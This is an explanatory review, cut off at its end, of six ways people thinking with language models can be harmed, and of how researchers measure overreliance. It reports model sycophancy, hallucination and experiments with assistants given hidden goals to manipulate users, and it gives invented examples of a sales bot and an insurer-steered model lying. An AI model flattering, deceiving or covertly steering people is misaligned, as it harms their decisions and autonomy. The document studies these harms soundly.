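# Failure modes of AI thought partnership: how to tell them apart and measure them

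## What it means to think with a language model, and six ways it can harm the thinker

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation. Many people give them defined tasks, such as translating a letter or shortening a memo, but people also use them to think. A doctor might talk through a puzzling case, a civil servant might work out a policy, and a student might test an argument before taking it to a tutor.

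Thinking with a language model often helps, but it can also harm the thinker in six ways that look alike from the outside and need different remedies. The person may accept the model's errors, expect too much or too little of it, misjudge their own work, pick up the model's slant, be manipulated, or lose a skill. Several fields study these harms, including psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines), and their overlapping vocabularies cause confusion.

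### Partners and tools

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) define a thought partner as a person or an AI system that thinks something through with someone else and helps them make progress. They discuss planning, learning, deliberating, making sense of data and creating things together. They want the partner to understand the person's goals, limits and false beliefs, and the person to be able to understand the partner. They also want both to work from a shared and accurate picture of the world.

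They judged that the language models of 2024 fell short of this because the models imitated what people write without robustly reasoning about the world or other minds. Models have improved a great deal since then, and people began using them as thought partners anyway. In practice, an AI thought partner is a language model, however close to the ideal, that someone reasons with over several turns instead of only giving it a defined task.

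An older kind of AI aid returns a single label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. The doctor, who already has her own view, sees the label and either keeps her view or changes it. Any influence the program has on her happens at that one step, so an experimenter can count how often it occurs.

A conversation has no such step, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. When a user has to choose between A and B, a language model may argue for both, recommend neither, or recommend A for reasons the user accepts while still choosing B. Part of an answer can be right and another part wrong. The model's text also affects how the user frames the problem. Suppose a doctor describes a patient's fatigue and the model offers five possible causes. She questions it closely about all five and rejects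 three, but never thinks of a sixth that the model left out. The model's list limited which causes she considered, even though she accepted nothing false.

### Traits of the models that matter here

Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Developers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one man's doctoral dissertation, and it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. Polish is a fair sign of knowledge in human writers, but a reader who relies on it with a model gets no warning of these errors.

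Part of the training makes this worse, because developers ask people to rate or compare a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers people prefer. Raters often prefer a confident-sounding answer whether or not it is correct, according to research that Ibrahim and colleagues review. Training on human approval can also amplify sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. People preferred the flattering models and trusted them more, so a developer who relies on user ratings has little reason to remove the flattery.

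Language models are also unevenly competent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that a model may answer expert-level science questions but fail at something that looks much simpler. The weak spots change with each new model, but a user still cannot treat success on a hard problem as decent evidence of success on an easier one, as they could with a colleague.

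### What research on automation found first

People had trouble working with capable machines long before chatbots. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The paper also describes paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

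In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these two failures misuse and disuse, and researchers still use the terms. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. (The word implies no malice, unlike "misuse" in current debates about AI and weapons.) Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. They added a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result.

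Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, separates two kinds of error that this bias causes. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error is following the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information.

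Her first experiment shows both. Eighty students did a simulated flight task, tracking a target, watching gauges and reporting their position. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. On average, students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

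Both errors carry over to language models, though omission may be harder to detect. Someone reading the transcript later can find a wrong diagnosis that the doctor accepted, but not the sixth cause of fatigue that the doctor never thought of.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined what happens over years to the operators of automated industrial processes. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they retrieve it often. An operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be out of practice when the plant behaves strangely and running it takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge also called the monitoring itself "an impossible task" when the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough,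 since a human then has no good way to judge the computer's decisions.

She also noticed that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most operator training. Someone whose job is to check a model's reasoning is in much the same position as the operators of those systems.

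### Trust, reliance and offloading

Trust and reliance are easy to confuse, so a study that measures one can seem to have measured the other. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is a person's expectation of how good the model is, and at what. Reliance is adopting the model's output or handing it a decision. Reliance can be appropriate, but it becomes overreliance when the output is wrong or the person should have kept the decision. The opposite failure, underreliance, is leaving good help unused.

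Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system without trusting it. Ibrahim and colleagues list motives other than trust, such as saving time and reducing workload, although at one point they oversimplify by describing overreliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds user error and the wish to avoid responsibility for a decision as further causes.

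Skitka's students, for example, followed most of the monitor's wrong instructions but afterwards estimated that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A trust questionnaire alone would have classed them as sceptics. Some may have lowered their estimate only after noticing mistakes, so the figure does not show exactly what they believed at the time.

*Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines cognitive offloading as the use of physical action to change a task's mental demands and so reduce mental effort. Examples include setting a phone reminder and tilting one's head to read a rotated picture. Writers on AI use the term more broadly, for handing over any mental work to an outside aid.

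Offloading is not a failure in itself. Few people regret leaving arithmetic to calculators, but Ibrahim and colleagues explain why calculators are a poor guide to language models. Calculators are highly reliable, the skill they replace is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm. A language model can take over judgement, writing and critical reasoning, where it is less reliable, and people need these same abilities to notice its mistakes. So it matters a good deal which part of the work someone hands over. A lawyer who has a model format her citations loses little, but if she has it decide which precedents matter, she may be giving up the judgement her job depends on.

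### The six failures

- Overreliance is adopting a model's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the model what one should not delegate. A traveller copies visa rules from a chatbot's answer without opening the embassy's website, and the rules are out of date.
- Miscalibrated trust is trust that does not match how often, or on which questions, the model is right. A cook who has had excellent recipes from a chatbot expects equally good advice on preserving food safely, where the same chatbot makes more mistakes.
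- Metacognition is the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, and metacognitive blindness is a failure to see how well one performs with the model, how much of the work was one's own, or what one could do without it. A student works through a problem set with a chatbot and walks into the exam sure that she can solve such problems alone.
- Bias transfer occurs when a systematic lean in a model's output shows up in the judgments of the person who used it. A manager discusses job applicants with a model that favours graduates of famous universities, and later ranks a fresh pile of applications the same way by herself.
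- Manipulation is influence that steers a person toward an end by getting round their reasoning instead of engaging it. A shopping assistant that its operator has set up to sell one phone plan warns a hesitating customer that the offer ends tonight, which is false.
- De-skilling is the loss of an ability that a person once had, visible as worse performance without the model; never acquiring the ability is never-skilling. After two years of having a chatbot write every difficult email, an office worker finds that he writes them worse on his own than he used to.

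Published lists of such harms group them differently. Collins and colleagues, for instance, put overreliance and damage to critical thinking under one heading. A single conversation can also contain several of the six harms.

### Harm compared with what?

Language models can also help the people who use them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logical reasoning, though they overestimated how well they had done. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites evidence that language models, used well, can durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories and help people with opposing views find common ground. Counting the mistakes people make with a model is therefore of little use unless we compare them with how those people would have done without it.

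In the flight experiment, on the 88 events where the monitor worked properly, Skitka's students responded correctly about 83 times with it and about 72 times without it. On the twelve events where it was silent or wrong, they gave about six fewer correct responses with it than without it. Overall, they gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the monitor and 83.68 without it. An evaluator could therefore correctly report a benefit by looking only at the total, or serious harm by looking only at the monitor's failures.

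Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. At the rates in that experiment, a monitor that failed on roughly a fifth of events would have given no net benefit. This assumes that students would have treated a worse monitor as they treated this one, which is doubtful. It also counts every event as equally important, but in a real cockpit one missed warning can matter more than many correct button presses.

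The comparison changes again over longer periods. Clinicians who routinely review AI-suggested diagnoses may do well in those sessions, but *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* asks whether they are still developing the diagnostic reasoning that unassisted practice would have demanded. Answering this would require comparing them with clinicians of similar experience who had worked without the AI, and testing both groups without it.

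## Deciding which failure you are looking at

Testing clinicians with the AI switched off would reveal a loss of skill, but it could easily miss a doctor whom the model was manipulating, or one who trusted it too much. Different failures need different comparisons, so an evaluator has to work out early which failures are plausible, and published classifications can help.

### Published classifications

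*Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (Oktar, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework called RISc, which sorts risks into three levels. Real-time risks arise within a single interaction, individual risks from one person's extended use, and societal risks from use across a society. Each level includes performance risks, where the model behaves badly, and utilization risks, where people use the model badly. The paper illustrates the resulting six categories with examples involving doctors and policymakers.

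| Level | Performance risk | Utilization risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Generic deliberation: a model leads a doctor to consider diseases that are common worldwide but rare locally | Credit assignment: it is unclear who is liable for a misdiagnosis that doctor and model reached together |
| Individual | User manipulation: a model nudges a policymaker toward policies that benefit its developer | Cognitive atrophy: a doctor who always uses the model gets worse at forming hypotheses |
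| Societal | Systemic fragility: central banks that rely heavily on a model are vulnerable to an outage | Homogeneity of thought: officials who all use one model write policies that neglect local needs |

User manipulation is another name for manipulation, and cognitive atrophy is another name for de-skilling. Homogeneity of thought is roughly what bias transfer would produce if a whole profession used the same model. Generic deliberation is harder to place because it describes the model's behaviour, and the harm depends on how the doctor responds. It leads to overreliance if she accepts a wrong diagnosis from the model's list, and to bias transfer if she later starts with the globally common diseases when working alone.

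The other two categories fall outside the six failures. A hospital may struggle to settle who is liable for a decision even when the doctor reasoned well. An outage harms everyone who depends on the service, including people who reason well, though it may also expose unnoticed de-skilling. RISc has no category for miscalibrated trust or metacognitive blindness. Oktar and colleagues touch on both when they discuss remedies, recommending teaching people what the models are good for and warning of "illusions of understanding".

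The levels are probably the most useful part of RISc for an evaluator, because they indicate how long to watch and how many people to include. An accepted error can show up in one session, but atrophy develops over repeated use, and homogeneity shows up only across a group.

Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish overreliance, a lapse of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which someone substitutes the model for their own judgement and learning. Each can occur without the other. A doctor who consults a model twice a year may accept a wrong answer one of those times. Her colleague may consult it about every patient, never receive a wrong answer, and still be losing the ability to diagnose alone. Overdependence is a habit that can cause de-skilling, so it works better as a warning sign than as a seventh failure.

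The distinction is not entirely clean, though, since a doctor who habitually hands over decisions that she ought to make herself fits both terms.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that AI companies and technical researchers have neglected de-skilling and addiction. The paper's keyword search of titles and abstracts from leading AI conferences found that ten of about 18,000 papers from 2025 dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. It found only two papers on addiction and none on de-skilling. Keyword searches miss papers that use other terms, which is a real problem in this field, but the gap in research is very large.

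One paper suggests that companies may prioritize harms that regulators already cover and that threaten sales, while researchers may prefer to study harms they can spot in a single output. Damage to someone's thinking may show only across many conversations. The paper recommends that developers train assistants to prompt users to reflect, and that they have assistants suggest or even enforce breaks.

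Their case that researchers neglect these harms is stronger than their case that the harms are widespread. They acknowledge that most of the studies they review are one-time surveys in which people report on themselves. Such surveys cannot easily separate the effects of AI from existing differences between people.

Addiction is not one of the six failures because it concerns control over use. Chalkidis and Søgaard adopt a definition of addiction as repeatedly failing to control a behaviour and continuing it despite significant harm. A person could meet that definition and still reason well in every conversation, or have excellent self-control and still accept every mistake the model makes.

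Papers define "overreliance" differently. *Brainrot* uses it to mean delegating too much at the expense of one's own abilities, which is close to overdependence. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines it as trust that exceeds what the system can do, which is a form of miscalibrated trust. Its survey of 119 software practitioners found "patterns consistent with overreliance" among people who turned to a model before documentation or colleagues but continued to verify its output. If overreliance instead means adopting wrong output, people who check the output and reject the mistakes are not overrelying. Comparing rates of overreliance from two papers therefore requires knowing what each one counted.

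### One wrong decision, six explanations

An invented study makes the differences easier to see. Doctors diagnose 100 cases, each as either a common disease or a rare one, and a later test establishes the right answer. For each case, a doctor first records a diagnosis alone, then discusses the case with a model and records a final diagnosis. The researchers also run the model by itself on the same case notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model always gives the doctor the same diagnosis it reaches alone. The doctors are right on 60 cases alone and 78 with the model, and the model alone is right on 80.

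These totals don't look alarming. Eighteen extra correct diagnoses are a large benefit. The doctors with the model score slightly below the model alone, but chance could easily produce a gap of two cases in 100.

The doctors could have reached 78 correct diagnoses in very different ways. The model is wrong on 20 cases, and because there are only two possible diagnoses, a doctor who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. The doctors might have accepted all 20 wrong answers and rejected two right ones, which would mean they followed the model almost blindly. Or they might have rejected ten wrong answers and twelve right ones, which would mean they were judging for themselves with mixed success.

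In one case from the invented study, the patient has the rare disease and the doctor's final answer is the common one. If the model said "common" and she dropped her own correct answer because she was running late, the failure is overreliance. If she saw no need to check the model because it had done well on a string of common cases and she expected it to be equally good on rare ones, her trust was miscalibrated. If the model said "rare" and she overruled it because she had credited herself with earlier successes that were mostly the model's, the failure is metacognitive blindness.

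The cause may also predate this case. After months with a model that emphasizes common diseases, the doctor may have begun to favour them herself (bias transfer). An insurer may have instructed the model to steer doctors away from the rare disease because treating it is expensive, so the model played down a telling symptom (manipulation). Or she may once have known the sign that separates the two diseases, but after years of relying on the model to spot it, she no longer notices when the model misses it (de-skilling).

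A user who adopts a wrong answer from the model has overrelied on it, whatever the reason. The other five failure modes mostly explain why a mistake happened or predict what will happen next, and several can apply to the same decision. Five questions help tell them apart, and all five are worth asking even after one has a clear answer.

### Was the output wrong?

If the model made no errors, the user can't have accepted any, but they may still have delegated work they should have done themselves. If the model was sometimes wrong, the evaluator needs to know what the user would have answered without it. For example, a doctor's final diagnosis that matches the model's mistake is weak evidence that the model misled her, because she might have made the same mistake on her own.

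Recording people's answers before they see the advice deals with most of this problem. Suppose that in the invented study the doctors' errors and the model's were independent. Without advice, the doctors are wrong on 40% of cases, so they would already have been wrong on about eight of the 20 cases the model got wrong. That leaves about 12 cases where the advice could have led them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

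Clinicians' and models' errors may not be independent, since hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals check for independence before they adopt a model, by sorting cases according to whether the clinician, the model, both or neither got them wrong. In its hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many. Clinicians can catch fewer of the model's mistakes when the errors overlap more.

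The doctor should record her first answer where the model cannot see it, because a model that has seen her answer no longer gives an independent opinion. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial, in which the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. Some people also change their minds just because they look again, so a careful study would include doctors who reconsider each case without advice.

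In ordinary use, a good model may make too few mistakes to study, and those it makes may fall on cases where the doctor would have struggled anyway. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting errors in cases they choose. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked on six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately, even though every physician in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Planted errors measure how people respond to mistakes, but not how often they meet them. A doctor using a good model would surely meet errors in far fewer than half of all cases.

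Accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. If a doctor in the invented study could not tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, she would do best to follow it every time, because it gets 80 cases right and she gets 60 right alone. She would then accept all 20 of its errors, and each would count as overreliance. Whether she should have acted differently depends on what she could have known about the model and about herself.

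### Does the person misjudge the model, or themselves?

Miscalibrated trust, a mistake about the model, is easy to confuse with metacognitive blindness, a mistake about oneself, because people who are pleased with a joint result seldom work out how much of it was their own. The evaluator has to ask about each separately and check the answers against different baselines.

Suppose a doctor in the invented study believes that the model alone would get 95 of the 100 cases right, when it gets 80. She overestimates the model. If she also believes that she would get 75 right by herself, and her own score matches the group's 60, she overestimates herself too. She could easily make either mistake without the other.

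Her estimate of how well she does *with* the model is harder to classify. It counts as metacognition because it concerns her own performance, but it may be wrong because she overrates the model. Asking all three questions usually shows where the mistake started, while asking only whether she found the model useful does not. According to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), people may not notice that they are offloading work, and across several studies they adopted AI output with little scrutiny while growing more confident in themselves.

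Users generally cannot work out the model-alone baseline from experience. Sánchez describes a program (not a language model) for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had deployed it before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who later did so across 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so they could not see the overall pattern. Without those error rates, a survey of their trust in the program could not have shown whether that trust was justified.

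### Do the errors lean one way?

If the doctors using the model mostly err by missing the rare disease, they may have picked up a bias toward common diagnoses from the model. But doctors may already lean that way, often sensibly, since the common disease is the better guess when the evidence is thin. So the evaluator has to compare the direction of their errors before and after the advice. If the model's errors don't lean the same way, any shift probably has another cause.

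Bias can arise without anyone intending it. Sánchez describes an algorithm that helped select American patients for extra care by using their predicted costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. It predicted costs accurately, as its designers intended, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. This bias would become bias transfer if the people who used the algorithm came to judge patients' needs in the same way.

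A doctor who repeatedly accepts a model's errors, all leaning the same way, shows both overreliance and bias, and it may be impossible to separate the two while she is still using the model. They can be separated by checking whether her errors still lean that way when she diagnoses new patients alone. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses persistence in much the same way. It describes a person who forms a belief because of what a model said, acts on it, and continues to hold and use it later in other situations. This continued use separates a lasting change of belief from one-off deference.

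In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a model where to buy groceries and goes to the upmarket supermarket it suggests. She becomes a regular, and over time she and others come to see her as rather posh, though on her own she might have chosen a discount store. This happens without any error by the model or any plan to change her.

### Does the influence serve someone's end, and does it depend on being hidden?

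*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, coercion and nudging. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and relies on facts and reasons that the other person can weigh, whereas manipulation may exploit a bias or misrepresent information. Coercion restricts a person's options by force, and nudging changes how the options are arranged. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

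Manipulation differs from bias in having an aim, but the two can look the same in a transcript. A model that tells a doctor a rare disease is "very unlikely here" may be repeating a bias in its training data or following an insurer's instructions. If the evaluator cannot read the instructions, the best available test is to compare the model with a neutral one on the same cases. To find out whether people are susceptible to manipulation, experimenters can write the model's hidden goal themselves.

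*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 233 people. Some discussed their choices with a neutral assistant, and others with one that had a hidden goal of steering them toward a harmful option. In emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant and 42.3% with the manipulative one. Most people in every group still described their assistant as helpful, so a satisfaction survey would have shown little sign of the manipulation.

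Akbulut and colleagues used a different control group, who read information cards instead of talking to a model. The cards favoured one side, as the model did. Their comparison therefore shows how much a steered conversation adds to one-sided reading. It cannot separate the effect of the model's goal from the effect of having a conversation at all, but a comparison with a neutral model can.

One rough check is to ask whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. A doctor who learned of an insurer's instructions to the model would discount its advice, but a sound argument remains sound after she learns who wanted her to hear it. The check is imperfect because guilt and flattery can work even on people who recognize them. Sycophancy is a borderline case because a flattering model may not be steering anyone toward a particular decision.

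Attempts at manipulation can also fail. Akbulut and colleagues count the attempt itself as a harm, because it disregards the person's right to think the matter through, and they measure attempts separately from changes in beliefs or behaviour. An evaluator who looks only at final decisions will miss the failed attempts.

### Does the harm remain when the model is gone?

People stop accepting a model's errors when they stop using it, but lost skill remains, and a bias they picked up from the model may remain too. An evaluator can check for these lasting effects with a withdrawal test. After a period of use, people work without the model, and the evaluator compares them with similar people who never had it. Scores from before they started using the model also help distinguish losing a skill from never having acquired it.

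In the invented study, the doctors' 60 correct diagnoses when working alone do not amount to a withdrawal test, because they may always have scored 60 or may have dropped from an earlier 70. Real studies can have a similar gap. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found fewer precancerous growths in unassisted examinations after their centres introduced an AI detector than before. But the study had no comparison group without AI, so other changes over the same months could explain some of the drop.

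If people do worse without the model, the pattern of their mistakes helps distinguish lost skill from bias. Extra mistakes on both diseases suggest lost skill. If the doctors mainly miss the rare disease, as the model did, bias is more likely. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) calls this second outcome mis-skilling, meaning that wrong or biased output has become part of how the clinician reasons.

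De-skilling comes from lack of practice, so it can happen even when the model makes no mistakes, and high accuracy is not evidence that users' skills are safe. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) contrasts asking how to approach a problem, which still leaves the user to practice solving it, with asking for the complete solution, which removes much of that practice. A model that is always right may even be worse for skills, since it gives people less reason to do the work themselves.

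A reliable aid does not always erode skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) offers an explanation based on work by Shaw and Nave. A student with a calculator still decides how to solve the problem, whereas someone who accepts a language model's answer with minimal scrutiny gives up control of the reasoning, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. The distinction is plausible, but a long conversation with a model can involve both, so a withdrawal test is a better guide to the effect on skill than how the conversation looks.

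### The six failures side by side

| Failure | Signature | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | The person adopts wrong output, often dropping a correct answer of their own, or delegates what they should have kept | Answers recorded before the advice against final answers, on the model's own errors or planted ones |
| Miscalibrated trust | The person expects the model to be right more often, less often or on different questions than it is | The person's estimates of the model against the model-alone baseline |
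| Metacognitive blindness | The person misjudges how well they do with the model, how much they contributed or what they could do alone | The person's estimates of themselves against their actual scores, with the model and alone, and against a record of who contributed what |
| Bias transfer | The person's judgments shift in the direction of the model's own lean, whether or not anyone intended it | The direction of errors before and after the advice, alongside the model-alone baseline, and again on new cases without the model |
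| Manipulation | The person moves toward someone's goal through influence that gets round their reasoning | A neutral model against a model with that goal |
| De-skilling | The person does worse without the model than they used to, even if the model was never wrong | A withdrawal test against earlier unassisted scores and against people who never had the model |

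## Measuring overreliance: does the person follow the model when it is wrong?

Overreliance is the easiest of the six failures to count, but researchers count it in several ways, which can give very different results for the same decisions.

### Why people accept wrong answers

People tend to make the effort to check an answer when a mistake would hurt. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, contrasts an email to one's boss, which people have good reason to check, with a guess about the mood of a tweet. People also defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem for anyone who thinks with a model. A doctor can look up a drug dose in seconds, but to check a diagnosis she may have to work through the whole case, which is the effort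 she was hoping to save.

The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Looking up a case is quick, so the lawyers probably saw no reason to doubt the citations. The model's fluent, confident prose may have reassured them. Such prose plausibly has this effect in general, but Sánchez notes that the clinical studies in that review did not test it directly.

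Experience only partly protects people from following a wrong suggestion. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures don't include unaided reading, so the gaps combine the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

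Temperament also matters. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people talked with an AI assistant. Of the traits on one questionnaire, a low need for cognition (little taste for effortful thinking) had the clearest link with being persuaded.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Most of these experiments use a judge-advisor design, which psychologists developed to study how people take advice from one another. The judge gives a first answer, receives advice, then gives a final answer. Judges usually give their own opinion too much weight when the advisor is human, so researchers have no reason to assume that people will follow a model too readily.

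The invented study uses this design. Its 100 cases turn out as follows.

| Doctor's first diagnosis | Model's diagnosis | Doctor's final diagnosis | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Doctor and model agreed from the start |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | The doctor accepted a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | The doctor rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | The doctor rejected bad advice |
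| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | The doctor gave up a right answer for a wrong one |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Doctor and model made the same mistake |

The crudest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the model's. Here it is 90%, but that overstates how much the doctor followed the model's advice, because the two already agreed on 60 cases before the doctor saw it.

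The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only changes of mind. The doctors disagreed with the model on 40 cases and switched to its answer on 30, which is 75%. Some papers divide by all decisions instead, which would give 30% here (30 of 100), so figures from two studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

Some advice is a number, and then people can move part of the way towards it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

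weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk of a stroke at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 60%, and revises hers to 50%. Her weight of advice is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely. The measure is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice.

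None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. If the patient's true risk was 20%, the same 0.75 reflects a serious mistake. Questionnaires are an even weaker substitute for counting errors. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI.

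### Separating good advice from bad

A better measure is how often the person ended up with the model's answer when the model was wrong. Raees and Papangelis review 22 experiments, 13 of which report overreliance in roughly this way. In the invented study, the model was wrong on 20 cases, and the doctors ended up with its answer on 16 of them, or 80%.

But on ten of those 16 the doctor was wrong before she saw any advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that the evaluator should set such cases aside, because when the model merely confirms a first answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it or on herself. They propose a pair of measures that use only the disagreements:

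- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the model was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the model was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. In the invented study, the model is right on 80 cases. The doctors were initially wrong on 30 of these and corrected 24, so their relative AI reliance is 24/30 = 0.80. The model is wrong on the other 20 cases. The doctors were initially right on ten of these and kept their diagnosis in four, so their relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.40. They accepted most of the model's useful corrections, but they also gave up most of their correct diagnoses when the model contradicted them.

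The final score of 78 doesn't show any of this. Doctors who followed the model almost blindly could also reach 78, with a pair of 28/30 = 0.93 and 0/10 = 0. So could doctors who judged for themselves with mixed success, with 18/30 = 0.60 and 10/10 = 1. A hospital would want to treat these two groups very differently, because the first would do badly with a less accurate model and the second is rejecting good advice.

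Two papers could also report different rates of overreliance from the same data. The rate would be 80% if they counted every case where the doctor's final answer matched the model's wrong one, which fits the broad definition of overreliance as adopting wrong output. It would be 60% if they counted only the cases where the doctor abandoned a right answer, which is a better estimate of how much harm the advice did.

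The relative self-reliance estimate of 0.40 is imprecise because it rests on only ten cases here. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.69. At these error rates, a study would need 1,000 cases to yield 100 of this kind, which is a strong practical argument for planting errors.

Leaving out shared mistakes also hides some harm. If a model sees the doctor's first diagnosis and flatters her by agreeing, the two will rarely disagree, so the two measures would barely detect the flattery, even though the false reassurance might stop her from looking further. A forced choice between two diagnoses also can't show when people give up a healthy doubt. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happens even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy. To detect it, a study needs to let doctors answer that they would order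 another test.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right on half of the reviews. When the advice came without explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. People in this group mostly stuck to their first answers, so their main problem was underreliance. Highlighting the words behind the AI's advice raised relative AI reliance to 0.39, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and barely changed relative self-reliance.

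### Is it a mistake to follow a model that is usually right?

Following a usually correct model can be the best policy, even though every error a person accepts that way counts as overreliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) therefore separates grading reliance by outcome (whether the advice was right) from grading it by strategy (whether following the advice was a reasonable policy).

Schemmer and colleagues argue that judging the model's advice case by case helps only if its errors have a pattern that someone could learn to recognize. If the errors are random, people should follow whichever does better on average, the model or themselves.

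Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this into a measurement. They start from a contradiction in the usual definitions. People with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less. The invented doctors fit this pattern. They score 78 against the model's 80, but the model was also wrong in 16 of the 22 cases they finally got wrong.

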